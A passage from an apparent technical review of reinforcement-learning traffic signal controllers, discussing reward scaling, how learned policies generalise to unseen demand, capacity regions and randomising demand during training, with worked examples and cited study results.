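Huang and colleagues trained only at peak volume, so their experiments do not measure how much harm varying volume does. In Kwesiga and colleagues' experiments, mixed demand slowed learning but did not prevent it. An agent trained on three O-D patterns reached a stable reward after about 1,250 episodes, compared with fewer than 500 for one trained on a single pattern.

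### Rescaling the reward

Researchers can rescale rewards to make peak and off-peak traffic more comparable, but some kinds of normalisation do not help. The 300-second divisor that Kwesiga and colleagues use keeps the numbers small, which helps neural networks to train, but it applies equally to peak and off-peak delay and leaves their ratio at 4.5. Dividing by the number of vehicles would reduce the ratio to about 2.3, the ratio of the average delays. Dividing each hour's total by the best achievable total for that demand would remove the difference entirely, and the best compromise cycle at the example junction would then be about 50 seconds instead of 57. That cycle is still wrong for both periods, because rescaling changes how the loss is shared between them but does not give the agent the information it needs to avoid the loss.

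A reward based on average speed is bounded by the speed limit, and a quiet minute can score as highly as a busy one. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) compared several rewards for DQN agents and found that speed-based ones gave the lowest waiting times across all demand levels. One explanation in the paper is that speed also accounts for vehicles creeping forward in a jam, which a count of stopped vehicles misses. The second-best reward was queue length near saturation and a penalty for lost time in saturated conditions. In light traffic, serving the longest queue was probably good enough.

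Pressure, the measure that MaxPressure uses, can also serve as the reward. *Lyapunov Function Consistent Adaptive Network Signal Control with Back Pressure* (2022) defines a reward of this kind as

R = −Σ |D_φ|

where D_φ is the pressure of phase φ and the sum runs over all phases. When traffic rises across a whole network, queues grow on both sides of each junction and partly cancel, so this reward can grow more slowly than total queue length. At an isolated junction with empty exit roads nothing cancels, and the pressure is just the queue. The scale problem is then as large as before.

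Another approach changes the objective. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2022), in *A meta–reinforcement learning algorithm for traffic signal control*, argue that a controller should minimise delay when traffic is unsaturated and maximise throughput, the number of vehicles served, when it is saturated. At the example junction, with 300 vehicles an hour on each phase, the 30-second and 60-second cycles both serve every vehicle that arrives, so they would get the same throughput reward even though their delays differ by 26 percent. Above capacity, the share of each hour spent serving vehicles matters most. With 10 seconds lost per cycle, a 60-second cycle leaves 83 percent of the time for green and a 120-second cycle leaves 92 percent.

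Kim and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains an agent on a range of related tasks so that it can work out which one it faces. Their algorithm summarises current conditions in a short list of numbers called a latent vector, which it uses to select the reward. In simulation, it successfully applied different rewards at different saturation levels. Engineers do not have to define the boundary between regimes, but a mistake near that boundary would make the agent pursue the wrong objective.

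One policy can also do well over a whole day without switching rewards. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a PPO agent on 24-hour episodes based on hourly counts from a junction in Kuwait. The agent chooses each green between 15 and 60 seconds from the queues, waiting times, current phase and elapsed green. Its reward combines three terms:

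r = 0.3N − 0.3Q − 0.3W/10

Here N is the number of vehicles that cross during the interval, Q the number queued and W their cumulative waiting time. Alsaqabi divides the two penalties by the number of lanes and clips the reward to the range from −100 to 100. The lane count is constant at one junction, so dividing by it leaves the ratio of peak to off-peak penalties unchanged. The N term offsets some of the extra penalty at busy times, and clipping limits the influence of extreme congestion.

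Over the full day, average delay was 46 percent lower than under a fixed-time plan and 34 percent lower than under a controller that sets greens from queue length, which suggests that a separate policy for each period is not always necessary. However, a 24-hour average has the same bias as a summed reward, because busy hours account for most of the vehicles and delay. A policy that performed poorly at night could still have produced these figures. The fixed-time plan also kept the same greens all day, which makes it a weaker baseline than a set of time-of-day plans.

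### Demand with little to learn from

Signal timing matters less when demand is very low or very high. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that below a v/c of about 0.5, minimum green times largely determine the timing. At 300 vehicles an hour on each phase, the example junction needs only 10 seconds of green per phase. If the minimum is 15 seconds, as in Alsaqabi's setup, switching as soon as the rules allow is close to the best the agent can do. When demand is well above capacity, most phases run to their maximum green, and both learned and actuated controllers behave much like fixed-time ones. Kwesiga and colleagues therefore used only O-D patterns with a v/c between 0.5 and 1.05.

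Laval and Zhou (2019), in *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Machine Learning*, found a stronger version of this effect across whole networks. Their 2020 paper, *Congested Urban Networks Tend to be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, extends the result to a wide range of street grids. They simulated two-way streets on a grid that wraps around at the edges, so no car leaves. Each lane is a row of one-car cells, and a car advances whenever the cell ahead is free. Drivers turn at random. Because the number of cars stays fixed, they could measure the average flow at every density from empty to full.

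Laval and Zhou compared three rules for giving green: to the longest queue, to a random direction and to the shortest queue. In lighter traffic, serving the longest queue usually carried far more vehicles than serving the shortest. The gap narrowed beyond the critical density, at which flow reaches its maximum, and in extreme congestion all three rules carried the same flow. In about two-thirds of the grids, serving the longest queue was already no better than random choice in moderate congestion. Laval and Zhou call this the congested network property.

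Their 2019 paper explains this with a probability argument. Suppose each approach has five cells, and each cell contains a car with probability k. The number of cars on the two north–south approaches then follows a binomial distribution with parameters 10 and k, and the same holds for east–west. If a controller always serves the shorter queue, the number of cars it serves is the smaller of the two. At k = 0.1, at least one direction is empty about 58 percent of the time, so the green serves no cars. At k = 0.5, this happens about 0.2 percent of the time. Even the worst choice then usually releases more cars than the roads downstream can accept, so those roads limit the flow.

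The probability argument assumes that cars are spread independently over the cells, but always serving the shorter queue makes the queues unequal. In the later simulations, signals that followed this rule ended up permanently green in one direction and red in the other. The argument therefore explains why even a bad decision can produce flow, but not what happens when a controller repeats it for an hour.

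Earlier theory gives another reason. A network's flow at a given density depends mainly on two ratios, the average block length to the average green time, λ, and the average red time to the average green time. Over all directions of a grid the second ratio is 1, because one street's red is the other's green. Signal timing then matters only through the average length of green. For equal blocks in extreme congestion, flow falls to zero along a straight line as density rises, with a slope of

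w = λ / (λ + 1/2)

where λ is in the model's own units. If λ is 1 and the cells are 90 percent full, the flow is w × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.07 cars per lane per time step. A queue discharging freely would reach 0.5. Changing which approach gets the green without changing its average length leaves this figure the same.

Laval and Zhou then trained agents at fixed densities. Each agent observed the number of vehicles on the eight roads into and out of its junction. Its reward was the flow through the junction minus the flow that longest-queue control would achieve at that density. This also normalises the reward, because it compares the agent with what was possible in the same traffic. In the 2019 experiments, agents rewarded for the raw flow learned more slowly and initially moved towards the wrong actions.

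Agents trained below the critical density (0.5 on this scale) came close to longest-queue control. Those trained above it did worse, and from about 0.7 they learned to give green to an empty road while the other was full. Further training in congestion also damaged policies that started out good. Policy-gradient methods learn from differences in how well actions turn out, so if every action yields the same flow, they have only noise to learn from. This would explain why an agent fails to learn, but not why it consistently learns the worst rule, a question Laval and Zhou leave open. With PPO in SUMO, their agent similarly learned a sensible policy at a density of 0.1 but failed to converge at 0.7.

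They advise discarding congested data and training only in free-flowing traffic, which, taken literally, would rule out many peak hours. But they held density constant, while in a city the signals help determine whether the network becomes that dense at all. Their results show that timing can do little for a network already jammed, but not how far good control early in the peak can prevent the jam. Their grids were also uniform, with origins and destinations spread evenly, unlike a city where most traffic heads for the centre.

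Other researchers deliberately train in heavy traffic. Huang and colleagues used only peak data to optimise the policy under pressure. In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) trained controllers near the capacity limit of MaxPressure, and these stayed stable over a wider range of demand than MaxPressure did.

The two positions are compatible because a junction near capacity differs from a jammed network. At a v/c of 0.9, the exit roads can still be clear, queues vary from cycle to cycle, and a few seconds of green make a large difference to delay. Once the exit roads are full, those seconds no longer matter. The most informative demand for training is therefore probably just below the level at which queues start to block upstream junctions. Training only at that level still leaves out quiet traffic, which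 the peak-trained agents in the last section handled poorly.

### Three kinds of non-stationary traffic

Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its response to the agent's actions changes over time. In traffic control, the term covers three processes that need different remedies.

Demand changes by the hour but largely repeats from day to day, so a training set can include those changes. If the agent can infer the current demand from what it observes, non-stationarity is no longer a problem, because the same demand always calls for the same response. Separate peak and off-peak policies address only this recurring variation.

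Demand also drifts over months as people move house, change jobs and choose new routes. Recorded data cannot include future traffic, but a training range can be wide enough to cover it. FHWA similarly suggests designing the initial plans for conventional signals to cover everything from almost no traffic to the point of congestion, including a future day's demand. Otherwise engineers have to retime the signals. FHWA says their own judgement, an incident, a new signal nearby or a call from the public may prompt them to do so.

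The third process occurs during training, as neighbouring agents change their policies and so change each other's arrivals. Huang and colleagues compared PPO with a separate critic for each agent against PPO with a central critic that receives observations from the whole network. Average travel time at peak was 298 seconds with separate critics and 231 with the central one, compared with 134 and 124 off-peak. They attribute the difference to neighbours updating simultaneously and to the difficulty of working out which agent deserved credit for a result. But a central critic also receives more information about demand, which would reduce the noise from varying arrivals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of neighbours learning at the same time. In the grid that Alegre and colleagues studied, simultaneous learning seemed to be only a minor obstacle, though they expected it to matter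 more in complex networks.

This last kind of non-stationarity ends when training stops and the policies are fixed. It returns if the controllers keep learning after deployment to follow slow changes in demand, because each junction that adapts changes the arrivals at the next one.

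## Tests on traffic the controller has not seen

Researchers measure overfitting to demand with zero-shot tests, in which they train a policy on some demand profiles, switch off learning and run it on others. Some policies trained on a single demand profile keep their advantage over conventional control when traffic changes, while others fall behind a fixed-time plan. Much of this conflict comes from differences between the tests in how far the new demand is from the training demand, how busy the junction was during training, how many movements it has and which conventional controller serves as the benchmark.

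### Unfamiliar O-D patterns at one junction

Kwesiga and colleagues tested what happens when vehicles enter and leave a junction in different proportions. Their simulated junction has a through movement and a left turn on each of its four approaches. American engineers call this an eight-phase junction because they number each movement as a phase. The agent gives green to two compatible movements at a time and must finish with one road before starting on the other. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, and the side street has one through lane and one left-turn lane. There are no right turns.

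The study trained one PPO agent, Model I, on a single origin-destination (O-D) pattern, A, and another, Model II, on patterns A, B and C. Patterns D, E and F were kept for testing. The benchmark was actuated control, with settings optimised in the signal-timing program Synchro separately for every pattern, including the three test patterns. This makes the comparison hard for the agents, because the actuated controller's settings were tuned for traffic the agents had not trained on. Each result comes from ten two-hour runs, with the first 15 minutes discarded.

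To express how different two patterns are, Kwesiga and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers devised for comparing images. It treats two O-D tables as lists of numbers, x and y:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a table's mean flow, σ² is the variance of its flows, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two tables, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The μ terms compare total volume, and the σ terms compare how unevenly traffic is spread and whether the same movements are busy in both tables. Identical tables score 1, so 1 − SSIM measures dissimilarity. Without the constants, doubling every flow gives a dissimilarity of 0.36. The dissimilarity from pattern A is 0.216 for pattern E, 0.455 for F and 0.603 for D.

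Both agents had trained on pattern A, and both beat actuated control there on all eight movements, with average delays 11 to 32 percent lower. The gains were smallest on the main street's through movements, at 11 to 14 percent, and reached about 30 percent on the side street. Model II did slightly worse than the specialist on two left turns but otherwise matched it. Training on the extra patterns took longer, but it barely worsened Model II's results on familiar traffic.

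On pattern D, Model I did worse than actuated control on the eastbound through movement and the eastbound left turn. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to Model I's failure to adapt its learned sequence and timing when eastbound demand changed. Model II still beat actuated control on every movement except the two quiet left turns mentioned in the last section. On pattern E, the two models performed similarly, and both beat actuated control on most movements. The results for pattern F fell between those for D and E, with Model II clearly better than Model I on the busier movements.

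Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that varied training makes a policy robust even to highly dissimilar demand. However, in their dissimilarity table, every test pattern is within 0.349 of a pattern Model II had trained on, while Model I was tested on one 0.603 from its training demand. Pattern D is 0.603 from A but 0.349 from B, F is 0.347 from both B and C, and E is 0.205 from C. Model II may have learned a general response to traffic, or it may cope only with demand reasonably close to a pattern it trained on. The results fit both explanations equally well, and testing Model II on a pattern far from A, B and C would separate them.

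### Predicting the loss from the distance

It is hard to tell from three test patterns how performance loss grows as test demand moves further from training demand. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, used twenty. Each scenario sends 4,000 vehicles through a simulated four-way junction in an hour, and the scenarios differ only in how the vehicles divide among the movements. For every scenario, they trained a learned controller, FRAP++, and calibrated an actuated controller. They ran each controller on all twenty scenarios, giving 400 test runs for each type.

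Their distance comes from the GEH statistic, which traffic engineers use to check simulated flows against counts:

GEH(A, B) = √[2(A − B)² / (A + B)]

A and B are flows in vehicles per hour, and engineers usually accept a value below 5 as a match. Taschin and Tonguz divide the hour into five-minute intervals, compare the two scenarios for each movement in each interval, and count how many values exceed 5.

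Travel time rose and throughput fell as this distance grew, for both controllers. Distance explained more of the variation in travel time for the learned controller. Taschin and Tonguz suggest that rule-based controllers are tuned to broad traffic patterns, whereas learned ones are optimised for specific data and degrade more sharply. The closer fit alone does not show that learned controllers degrade more sharply, only that their loss is more predictable. An older distance measure based on hourly volumes predicted the loss much less well.

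The threshold can also miss changes that matter. In the example junction from earlier sections, moving 100 vehicles an hour from one phase to the other raises average delay by half under the memorised timetable, but the GEH values for that change are 3.9 and 4.3, which both count as a match. The distance formula also uses vehicle counts per interval, while the threshold of 5 comes from hourly flows. A rise from 600 to 900 vehicles an hour would overload the example junction, but over five minutes it is a rise from 50 to 75 vehicles, which scores only 2.2 on that formula.

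*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms covariate shift and concept shift for two causes of performance loss described earlier. Covariate shift means that the agent meets observations that were rare in training, and concept shift means that familiar observations are followed by different traffic than in training. More training data can fix covariate shift, but concept shift persists unless the agent can infer the demand. Both distance measures compare demands, not observations, so neither shows which kind of shift a controller will face.

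### More traffic and less traffic

Changing the volume of traffic is a simpler test than changing its pattern, and it has produced some of the most favourable results. Alsaqabi trained a policy on the 24-hour profile of the Kuwaiti junction, then scaled every flow up or down by 15 percent. At the higher volume, average delay was 29.4 seconds per vehicle under the learned policy, 46.8 under the controller that sets greens from queue length and 52.1 under fixed-time control. At the lower volume, the figures were 26.3, 35.8 and 43.3. From the lower volume to the higher, the learned policy's delay rose by only 12 percent, although traffic rose by 35 percent.

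Alsaqabi also trained on weekdays and tested on the weekend, when the peaks are lower and come at different times. Delay under the learned policy was 25 percent lower than under the queue-based controller on Friday and 34 percent lower on Saturday. Hourly plots for the medium-demand weekday show that the learned policy had the lowest delay throughout the day and night, not just on average. It kept greens near the 15-second minimum in quiet hours and lengthened them at the peak, which a memorised timetable would not do.

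These tests stay close to the training data. A full day already contains quiet and busy hours, so adding 15 percent produces unfamiliar volumes only around the peak, and the turning ratios do not change. The junction also has plenty of spare capacity for most of the day, with an average of about 1,500 vehicles an hour spread over twelve approach lanes. Alsaqabi describes the 15 percent test as a check against errors in traffic counts and day-to-day fluctuation, and the results support robustness to variation of that kind.

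In *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations*, Li, Niu and Yu (2025) trained one agent to control all the junctions of a small network under fixed origin-destination demand, then tested it on demand that fluctuated by 10, 20 and 30 percent. It still shortened queues substantially. However, this agent could do less damage than most, because the cycle length, left-turn greens and offsets were fixed, and at each step it could change the green split at one junction only by a small amount, within set limits. Under these rules, a policy that responds badly to new traffic drifts towards a poor split, but it cannot stop serving an approach or switch phases every few seconds.

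Ceton's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Traffic Signal Control*, reports a much worse result. Ceton trained a PPO agent at a four-way junction with a total of 1,800 vehicles an hour, then tested it with a third more, two-thirds more and twice that volume. The measure was time loss, the extra seconds a vehicle needs compared with driving freely. The table gives median values for the lightest, second-lightest and heaviest volumes. The extended version of MaxPressure holds every green for at least 13 seconds.

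| Controller | 1,800 vehicles an hour (training volume) | 2,400 vehicles an hour | 3,600 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 26 s | 80 s | 116 s |
| MaxPressure | 28 s | 98 s | 134 s |
| Extended MaxPressure | 32 s | 41 s | 100 s |
| Fixed-time plan | 38 s | 78 s | 87 s |

With a third more traffic, the agent's time loss tripled and its advantage over the fixed-time plan disappeared. The junction could have served this traffic, since extended MaxPressure kept time loss at 41 seconds. Ordinary MaxPressure, which changed phase too often, did even worse than the agent. Ceton concludes that longer greens work better in heavy traffic. This fits Webster's formula, in which the best cycle lengthens as traffic increases. An agent has little reason to learn long greens while training in light traffic, where they only keep other drivers waiting.

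Ceton also trained agents at each of the three heavier volumes. They did well at all three, including the volumes they had not trained on, but the agent trained at 1,800 vehicles an hour was still the best at that volume. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that their agents, trained on peak traffic, fell behind MaxPressure in off-peak hours.

### The capacity region

Average travel time is not a fair measure when a controller cannot serve the demand. At the example junction with 900 and 300 vehicles an hour, the queue on the busy phase grows throughout the run under the memorised timetable. The average extra wait on that phase is 6 minutes in a one-hour run and 12 minutes in a two-hour run, so the result depends on how long the simulation runs.

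Song and colleagues therefore ask under which combinations of demand a controller remains stable, meaning that queues do not keep growing. They call this set the controller's capacity region, and they compare travel times only where all the controllers are stable. To detect instability, they give each entry road an unlimited backup queue for vehicles that cannot get in, then use statistics from those queues to classify each run as stable or unstable. Without these queues, the results could omit vehicles stuck outside a full network.

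At the example junction, the shape of the stable region depends on the type of controller. Under the memorised timetable, the junction is stable when both flows are below 750 vehicles an hour, so the region is a square. A controller that keeps the 60-second cycle but divides the 50 seconds of green freely is stable whenever the two flows add up to less than 1,500, so its region is a triangle with twice the area of the square. The demand of 900 and 300 lies inside the triangle but outside the square. A policy that had memorised a timetable would have a rectangular region, whatever neural network it used.

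Song and colleagues simulated a corridor of three junctions with one lane in each direction. They trained their PPO controllers on a single demand, 700 vehicles an hour in every direction, which is close to MaxPressure's limit. They tried one central controller, a separate controller for each junction, and one policy shared by all three junctions. Each of these designs was stable over a substantially larger set of demands than MaxPressure was. In an earlier paper, *Capacity Region Evaluation for Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the same group reported that a learned controller was stable over a larger set of demands than traditional methods, within the theoretical limit, and had lower travel times where both were stable.

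The shared policy also worked on a corridor of 13 junctions with very uneven traffic: 800 vehicles an hour eastbound, none westbound and 100 each way on the side roads. At the best spacing between junctions, 57 percent of eastbound vehicles crossed all 13 without stopping.

These results suggest that training on one demand does not always produce a timetable, and the set-up helps to explain why. Arrivals were random, so the agents gained by responding to them. They observed only traffic density on the incoming lanes and had no timer. They also trained near the limit of capacity, where long greens work well. Song and colleagues chose that demand because they expected it to produce policies that generalise.

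Song and colleagues attribute MaxPressure's smaller region partly to the corridor, where vehicles on the main road pass through more junctions and so depend on more signal decisions. Changeovers may also play a part. Each phase change takes 2 seconds of a 17-second decision interval, so a controller that switches at every opportunity loses 12 percent of the time, while one that holds each green for three intervals loses 4 percent. Longer greens rescued MaxPressure in the second column of the Delft table, and they might have narrowed the gap here too.

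All these junctions have two phases and no turning traffic. The agent only chooses between keeping the green and switching it, and when one road's queue is growing, there is only one other road to take green time from. The region also shows only where queues stay bounded, not how long drivers wait, so a policy could be stable in light traffic and still hold greens far too long.

### Surges, incidents and larger networks

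Researchers had found the same weakness years earlier, mostly with older algorithms. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a variant of DQN on four hours of weekday morning traffic, based on counts from a real junction. They simulated the end of an event by multiplying traffic from the north by 2.5 for two hours. Traffic moved much more slowly under an agent trained only on the ordinary morning than under one trained with the surge, and the first agent's results varied widely from run to run. When an incident blocked part of one approach, some travel times almost tripled.

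For agents tested on the scenario they were trained on, the advantage over actuated control also depended on demand. Travel time was 33 percent lower than under actuated control on the ordinary morning, 22 percent lower with extra traffic heading to an event, 4 percent lower with traffic leaving one, and 2 percent lower when demand fell by 30 percent. A learned controller can therefore lose its advantage in a new scenario without having overfitted, because that scenario leaves less room to improve on actuated control. Distinguishing this from overfitting requires a comparison with an agent trained on the new demand. Taschin and Tonguz provide one for every pair of scenarios, but Kwesiga and colleagues do not for pattern D.

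A controller can perform better in a test with a short surge than in one with a sustained increase. Ceton tripled the traffic from the north and south for 300 seconds, adding about 150 vehicles, and then returned to the training volume. The PPO agent brought the number of vehicles back to normal in about 550 seconds. MaxPressure needed about 800, and the fixed-time plan never fully recovered. Yet the same PPO agent's time loss tripled when traffic stayed a third higher. After a short surge, arrivals return to the volume the agent trained on, which leaves spare capacity to clear the queue. A lasting increase removes the spare capacity that its short greens depended on.

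Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) extended these tests to whole road networks in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*. Their controllers represent vehicles, lanes and signals as a graph, so the same neural network can run on any street layout. IG-RL learns the average future reward of each action, while DGRL learns the whole distribution of possible rewards. Both trained on random networks of two to six junctions and then ran on regular grids of different sizes, with a vehicle entering the network every half second to four seconds on average.

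DGRL had lower delays in small grids with heavy traffic, and IG-RL had lower delays in large grids with lighter traffic. Testing at only one grid size and demand could therefore have made either design look better. IG-RL also changed phases more often. In a two-by-two grid with 1,800 vehicles an hour, about 11 percent of its signals switched at each one-second step, compared with 3 percent for DGRL. Shi and colleagues observed that such frequent switching could lead to gridlock, while DGRL switched so slowly that it held up heavy traffic to let less busy lanes advance.

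They then combined the two by averaging their estimates of each action's value, with 60 percent of the weight on IG-RL. In a network that none of the controllers had trained on, the combined controller matched IG-RL's total travel time at normal demand, and its total was 17 percent lower than IG-RL's at double demand. It handled the surge better than the other controllers, but none handled it well. Even the combined controller's total was ten times as high at double demand as at normal demand, with only twice as many vehicles on the road.

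The colour charts that compare the designs also rescale delay separately for each combination of grid size and demand, so that the best controller scores 0 and the worst 10,000. They show the ranking but not how much a controller's performance drops when traffic gets heavier. Later researchers have addressed this gap in different ways, some using distances between demands and others using capacity regions. Devailly and colleagues, who developed IG-RL, have since added a learned model of traffic to the graph approach so that it can also transfer to new networks and new constraints on the controller.

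### Why the results disagree

The dissimilarity measure that Kwesiga and colleagues use can put several of these tests on one scale. If every flow is k times its training value, the formula without its constants reduces to SSIM = (2k / (1 + k²))². The table covers policies trained on a single demand profile (a whole day in the Kuwaiti case) and lists the tests in order of dissimilarity.

| Test | Change in demand | 1 − SSIM | Result for the learned policy |
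|---|---|---|---|
| Alsaqabi | All flows 15% higher or lower | 0.02–0.03 | Delay 26–37% lower than under queue-based control |
| Ceton | All flows a third higher | 0.08 | Time loss triples, level with fixed-time control |
| Kwesiga and colleagues, pattern E | New O-D pattern | 0.22 | Beats optimised actuated control on most movements |
| Ceton | All flows doubled | 0.36 | Time loss a third higher than under fixed-time control |
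| Kwesiga and colleagues, pattern D | New O-D pattern | 0.60 | Worse than optimised actuated control on eastbound movements |

Distance partly explains the results, since the smallest change in demand did no harm and the largest did. It doesn't explain why a third more traffic, at a distance of 0.08, caused severe harm while a new pattern at 0.22 caused none. The harm depends on whether the policy's usual timing can still serve the new demand, which the index doesn't measure. A modest rise in traffic can exceed what that timing can serve, while a larger rearrangement can leave every movement with enough green.

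The load during training helps to explain the second row. The losses depend on which of two traffic patterns the controller trained on, although a dissimilarity measure gives the same value either way. A policy that learned short greens in light traffic can become unstable when traffic grows, while one that learned long greens near capacity mostly adds a few seconds of delay when traffic is light. For the same reason, a time-of-day plan for the peak serves quiet hours tolerably. This suggests that testing a controller trained in light traffic on heavier traffic is more informative than the opposite test, and that good results in lighter traffic do not guarantee the same in heavier traffic.

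A controller can fail in more ways at a more complex junction. With two phases, a policy that responds to queues at all will usually shift green towards the longer queue. When the agent chooses among eight pairs of movements, a new O-D pattern can require pairs it rarely had reason to choose in training. It may then respond sensibly to most of the junction but neglect one approach, as Model I did with eastbound traffic. Tests on the two-phase corridor, where single-demand training worked so well, do not cover this kind of failure.

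The same policy in the same traffic can look good or bad depending on the controller it is compared with. At 2,400 vehicles an hour, the agent in the thesis did well against ordinary MaxPressure but badly against the version with 13-second greens. A fixed-time plan is usually easier to beat than actuated control because it cannot react, but it compares better in very heavy traffic, when most actuated greens run to their maximum anyway. Actuated controllers also vary. Kwesiga and colleagues tuned theirs for each test pattern, whereas Rodrigues and Azevedo used their simulator's default settings. The queue-based controller in the Kuwaiti test fixes the length of each green when it begins and, unlike ordinary actuated control, does not extend it while cars keep arriving. Percentage improvements from these studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

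### What constant test runs miss

Most of these tests keep demand steady within each run. Kwesiga and colleagues hold one O-D pattern for two hours, and the warm-up they discard includes the only period when traffic builds up. Taschin and Tonguz spread the 4,000 departures in each scenario at random across the hour, so the average rate stays constant, although their distance measure could detect a change in it. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) uses a single demand profile in each one-hour test run, including the run on a pattern held back from training. A capacity region requires steady demand by definition, because it describes how queues behave in the long run.

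Steady runs test a controller in quiet traffic and at the peak, but not during the change from one to the other. Suppose the example junction runs the memorised timetable through an hour with 900 and 300 vehicles and then returns to 600 and 600, the demand that the timetable was made for. At the end of the first hour, the busy approach has an excess queue of 150 vehicles. Its phase can serve 750 vehicles an hour and 600 are arriving, so the queue takes another hour to clear. The extra waiting in that second hour is 75 vehicle-hours, an average of 225 seconds for each of the 1,200 vehicles that arrive. In a steady test at 600 and 600, the measured delay would be 25 seconds.

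A policy that responds to traffic can also perform poorly when demand changes. It has to detect the change from a few cycles of queues, when rising demand still looks like a chance bunch of cars. If it reacts late, it starts the peak with a queue that would not have formed under steady demand. The jam that Zheng and colleagues saw at about 19:00 began with an abrupt rise in demand.

The exceptions fill only part of the gap. The event tests by Rodrigues and Azevedo and the 300-second surge switch from one constant level of demand to another, while real peaks usually build over many minutes. Alsaqabi simulates whole days from hourly counts, including the morning and evening rises, but reports delay by the hour, so a queue that forms and clears within an hour is hard to see. Ceton borrowed two suitable measures from control engineering. Overshoot is how far the number of vehicles rises above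 its normal level, and settling time is how long it takes to return. Applied to a gradual rise and fall in demand, these measures would show whether a controller gets through a peak, unlike an average over a steady hour.

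## Randomising demand during training

Training on many demand profiles is the most direct remedy for a policy that has overfitted to one. Domain randomisation does this by drawing new simulator settings at the start of every training episode. Robotics researchers have used it widely to train robots in simulation for work with real motors and objects. For a traffic signal, the settings can include arrival rates, turning ratios, driver behaviour and detector errors.

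### The best average over many demands

Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, write the objective as

π* = arg max over π of E_μ∼M [ E_τ∼π(·|μ) [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] ]

Here μ is one set of simulator settings, M is the distribution that training draws μ from, and τ is the sequence of observations and actions in one episode. The inner expectation is the average return under one set of settings, and the outer one averages that over M. If M contains only one demand profile, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

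A timetable that earns a good return on one demand can do badly on this average. Suppose M contains two demands for the example junction from earlier sections, one with 900 vehicles an hour on the first phase and 300 on the second, and one with the reverse. At a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, a phase with 900 arrivals an hour needs green for at least half the cycle. A timetable that served both demands would have to give each phase half the cycle, leaving no time for the 10 seconds of lost time. Every timetable therefore overloads one phase in at least one of the two demands, and that phase's queue grows for the whole episode. A policy that reacts to queues can give the longer green to whichever phase needs it, so it earns a far higher average return.

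*TransferLight* (Schmidt, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that identical traffic in every episode drastically limits what the agent explores, as well as causing overfitting. If some episodes are quiet, some busy and some lopsided, the agent meets long queues and nearly empty roads during training and has some basis for handling them later. The TransferLight controller is trained on varied road networks as well as varied traffic, and it uses the same neural network at every junction.

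Randomisation does not tell the agent which demand it is facing. Instead of the value V(s | λ₀) for a single set of arrival rates, an agent trained on many rates learns approximately

V(s) = Σ_λ P(λ | s) · V(s | λ)

where P(λ | s) is the probability that the arrival rates are λ when the agent observes s. An agent that sees only ten waiting cars, as in the earlier example, can do no better than a green time between those that suit light and heavy traffic. Without memory of how the queue grew, randomised training therefore produces a good compromise, which can still be wrong for every individual demand.

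### Turning ratios on a road in Taoyuan

Huang and colleagues randomise only the turning ratios, in three steps at the start of each episode. For each movement m with original ratio rₘ, the method draws a noise factor εₘ uniformly between −δ and δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1. It then scales the ratio and divides by the sum, so that the ratios add up to 1 again:

r̂ₘ = rₘ(1 + εₘ)

r′ₘ = r̂ₘ / Σₖ r̂ₖ

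Suppose 20 percent of vehicles on an approach turn left, 70 percent go straight and 10 percent turn right, and the draws are +0.25, −0.10 and +0.10. The scaled ratios are 0.25, 0.63 and 0.11. Dividing each by their sum, 0.99, gives 25.3 percent turning left, 63.6 percent going straight and 11.1 percent turning right. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the approach, left turns rise from 200 to 253 and through traffic falls from 700 to 636. With δ at 0.3, the left-turn share could range from about 12 to 32 percent. Huang and colleagues do not give the value of δ they used.

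The noise is proportional to the original ratio, so a movement that carries most of the traffic usually still does, and an empty movement stays empty. This keeps the episodes realistic, but unless δ is large, the agent never trains on events such as a road closure that sends hundreds of vehicles into a little-used left turn.

Huang and colleagues keep the volume entering the network constant because they worry that changing it would make rewards unstable. Volumes inside the network still change. In the example, 636 vehicles an hour continue to the next junction instead of 700.

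The experiment simulated Zhongzheng East Road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, which has five signalised junctions close together, in Vissim with only four-wheeled vehicles. All the agents trained on the peak hour from 9:00 to 10:00, with about 4,800 vehicles. The researchers then tested them on that hour and on the hour from 21:00 to 22:00, with about 1,800. Some agents observed only their own junction, some also observed neighbouring junctions, and some the whole network. The table gives average seconds per vehicle.

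| Controller | Peak travel time | Peak waiting time | Off-peak travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 384 | 353 | 129.2 |
| MaxPressure | 266 | 286 | 126.6 |
| Static ratios, own junction | 266 | 228 | 132.2 |
| Static ratios, neighbours | 250 | 215 | 130.3 |
| Static ratios, whole network | 262 | 231 | 135.7 |
| Randomised ratios, own junction | 243 | 228 | 129.4 |
| Randomised ratios, neighbours | 231 | 231 | 124.4 |
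| Randomised ratios, whole network | 256 | 219 | 119.3 |

Randomising demand lowered off-peak travel time for all three kinds of agent, by 2, 5 and 12 percent. Two of the three then beat both conventional controllers, but the agents that observed only their own junction were still slightly slower than the fixed-time plan.

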